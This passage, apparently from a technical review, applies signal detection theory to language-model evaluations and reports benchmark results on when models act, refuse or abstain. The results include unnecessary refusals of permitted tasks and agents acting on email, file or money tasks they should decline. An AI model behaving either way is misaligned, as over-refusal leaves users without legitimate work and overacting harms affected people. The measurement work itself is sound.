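The changes in d' had no consistent direction, but the confidence interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where no condition produced nearly the same answer throughout, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d' in three. The separation between the two measures is good but not perfect, so small changes in d' after a change of prompt shouldn't count as evidence of better discrimination.

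### Why c from two tests isn't comparable

The zero point of c is the midpoint between one test's two evidence curves, and another test has different curves. Harder absent objects lower c on POPE even when the threshold stays put. Dong and colleagues measured c for four open models on several tests, counting "yes" or a decision to act as the positive response:

| Model | When2Tool | QuestBench | ACPBench | CaT-Bench |
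|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.42 | +0.71 | +0.40 | −1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.73 | −0.06 | +0.65 | −1.43 |
| gemma-3-12b | −1.13 | +0.91 | +0.31 | −0.59 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −1.44 | +1.38 | +0.62 | −0.86 |

When2Tool has models judge whether a task needs a tool, and QuestBench has them judge whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. ACPBench has them judge whether an action is possible in a planning problem, and CaT-Bench has them judge whether one step of a recipe must come before another. Mistral is the most conservative of the four models on QuestBench and the most liberal on When2Tool, so neither criterion describes its general level of caution.

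The prompt affects c even when the texts are the same. In Laubrock's experiment, swapping the order of the options "human" and "AI" moved c by 0.78 on average. Raising the temperature can also shift it. Comparisons of c therefore require the same questions, prompt and settings.

### FLIPACT's fixed zero

To compare criteria on a common scale, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool on a physical object. For each question, a rule computes how strong the case for acting is. FLIPACT does not measure hallucination, so its results do not show which models invent fewer facts or objects.

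Each question describes a state, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a particular tool would be a wise choice. The rule represents the state as a number v, where 0 is the goal, and the tool's effect as a number m. The evidence for acting is how much closer to the goal the tool brings the state:

evidence = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is "yes" if the result is above zero. A very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. A humidifier adds 2 and an industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, which gives:

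| | Humidifier | Industrial dehumidifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room | +2, yes | −3, no |
| Dangerously wet room | −2, no | +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, so a model can't succeed just by knowing what a humidifier is for.

Dong and colleagues then fit an S-shaped curve to each model's answers:

chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (evidence − τ)))

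The slope a replaces d', and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, replaces c. A positive τ means the criterion is conservative. Qwen3-32B has a slope of 0.58 and a τ of +0.14, so by its fitted curve it approves 84% of actions with an evidence score of +3 and 14% of those with a score of −3. Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.44 and a τ of +2.78, so the corresponding rates are 52% and 7%.

The study covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Slopes generally rose with size within a family and correlated at about 0.7 with d' on three of four other tests of when to act. With reasoning switched off, 21 models had a well-determined crossing point, and 18 of them were conservative. Size didn't determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

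The fixed zero solves only part of the problem. Models responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative but hardly to its size, so the S-curve doesn't describe their answers closely. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is an extrapolation. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on its sign and rank. They also found that τ is almost exactly −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d', with c and d' calculated from the same questions. If two models both had a c of +0.5, τ would be about 1.5 for one with a d' of 1 and 0.7 for one with a d' of 2, so the model that discriminates less well would look more cautious.

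τ also does not predict caution on other tests. Its correlation with c was close to zero on When2Call (a test of whether to call a tool) and QuestBench, and weak on When2Tool. The correlation was 0.51 on a fourth test, but that result depended on three models. FLIPACT allows a fair comparison of models on its own questions, but it has not shown that each model has a general level of caution that stays the same across tests.

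### Caution or a preference for the word "No"

A model may answer "no" because it requires more evidence before acting, or because it tends to say "no" whatever the question. To separate these explanations, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking, for instance, whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant approving the action. A cautious model should switch to "yes", while a model biased towards "no" should keep saying it.

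Let τ_d be the threshold for acting and b the preference for "No". The original wording gives a crossing point of τ_d + b and the reversed wording gives τ_d − b. Their average is therefore τ_d, and half their difference is b.

| Model | τ, original wording | Threshold for acting, τ_d | Preference for "No", b |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
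| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Only gemma-2-27b and phi-4 are cautious, although all four models look cautious on the original wording. Qwen3.5-27B said "yes" to 18% of the original questions and also rarely said "yes" when asked whether the action was a mistake. Two smaller Qwen3.5 models behaved the same way. The other 12 models tested remained conservative after the correction, though the reversed answers were noisier and some of their curves fitted badly.

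The same ambiguity affects POPE. A negative c may reflect a bias toward judging that objects are present or a bias toward answering "yes". An evaluator could add questions such as "Is the chair missing from the image?" and compare the two sets of answers. This works only if the model can interpret negation, and Laubrock found that several base models judged negated statements poorly even though their activations contained the right answer. The evaluator should therefore confirm that discrimination is similar under both wordings before interpreting b.

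### Moving the criterion inside the model

Dong and colleagues made models readier to act either by steering their activations or by distillation, which means training each model to imitate its own steered copy. The distilled models gave these results on FLIPACT questions held back from training:

| Model | Slope a | Crossing point τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
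| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | above +3 → +0.19 | 59% → 62% |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, but that alone doesn't show that discrimination stayed the same. The data were precise enough to rule out a change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models. On five other tests, the AUC of every distilled model stayed within 0.02 of the original's, which is better evidence that discrimination didn't change.

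One of these results shows how d' can mislead an evaluator. On QuestBench, distillation raised Qwen3-8B's d' by 0.72, which looks like a large improvement, but its AUC fell by 0.01. The model's z-ROC slope was 1.42, so its evidence varied more on noise trials than on signal trials, and a laxer threshold was enough to raise d'.

Most of the shift on FLIPACT was a stronger preference for "Yes". For Qwen3-8B, the share of actions approved rose by 30 points under the original wording and fell by 11 under the reversed wordings. But some general readiness to act carried over to tests where the reply isn't "yes" or "no". On those tests, the distilled models moved further than versions trained to imitate a copy that merely favoured "Yes".

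Steering also changed the criterion, though less reliably. On When2Call, it shifted the criterion significantly toward acting in 11 of 16 models, but only four passed all the checks against random and related directions.

Pushing every model towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test and clearly raised it in two. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the push, five combinations improved and one got worse. Adding a constant, chosen in the same way, to the score of the answer word improved five of 20 combinations and harmed none. A developer who can read the answer probabilities can therefore set the threshold with a small labelled sample, and gains little from steering.

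### When does a change count as a pure criterion shift?

Changing the threshold rarely leaves the estimated d' exactly the same, so an evaluator needs a rule for how much change to allow. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) calls a change a pure criterion shift if d' moves by at most 0.10 and c moves by more than 0.10. That tolerance for d' is far too small for the study's data.

Zhou used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge from photographs whether earthquake-damaged buildings were unsafe. The model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. After Zhou steered it along a direction associated with fear, estimated from unrelated pictures, it flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and 10 of the others. The criterion fell from +1.35 to −0.16 and d' from 1.52 to 1.03, so by the rule this was not a pure shift. Zhou concludes that steering mainly changed the criterion and did not improve discrimination.

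The evidence for a fall in d' is very weak. If the original model had wrongly flagged one building instead of none, its d' would have been 1.03, and there would have been no fall. The steered model has no rates near 0 or 1, but its d' still has a margin of error of about ±0.65. Reducing that to ±0.10 would take more than 1,300 buildings of each kind. The change in c is much more reliable, since it would still be about 1.3 with that one false alarm.

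Zhou's control shows that the rule can also reject a real threshold change. Lowering the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until it flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model did, reduced d' from 1.52 to 0.53. That drop is ten times the tolerance, although the evidence hadn't changed.

Zhou takes this control as a reason to prefer steering, which had a d' of 1.03 when it flagged the same number of buildings. The values of d' and c imply that the lower cut-off caught 25 unsafe buildings and wrongly flagged 13 others, while steering caught 28 and wrongly flagged 10. A difference of three buildings in each group could easily be due to chance.

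A better rule would compare AUCs, or hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within the tolerance, as Dong and colleagues' AUC test does. A small study would then be inconclusive, which is more accurate than classifying the change from a point estimate.

### Tests that count abstaining as "yes"

Values of c can also differ because researchers disagree about which response is the positive one. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models as agents that can send emails, change files or move money. Each of the 263 task pairs contains a task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version it should decline, for instance because two sources conflict. They treat abstaining as the positive response, so a hit is a justified refusal and a false alarm is an unnecessary one. A positive c then means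 that the model leans towards acting.

Treating acting as "yes" leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c:

| Model | d' | c, abstaining is "yes" | c, acting is "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | +0.76 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | +0.54 | −0.54 |

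Most of FLIPACT's models were reluctant to approve an action, while nearly all of AgentAbstain's leaned towards taking one. Without this conversion, the two tests would seem to agree, because most models have positive criteria on both. The models and tasks also differ, so even the converted values don't show which group is more cautious.

The comparison is fairer within AgentAbstain. Discrimination (d') ranged from 0.99 to 2.06, and the confidence intervals of the lowest and highest models don't overlap, so the models differ in discrimination as well as in their willingness to act. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 discriminated about equally well but had very different thresholds for acting. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d' hardly changed, but the bias towards acting grew by 0.27 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.41).

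The software connecting a model to its tools can also matter. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a different agent framework and through a different provider, it correctly declined 92% of the tasks it should have declined, up from 79%, but completed 70% of the tasks it should have carried out, down from 76%. A developer who changes the framework should therefore measure the criterion again.
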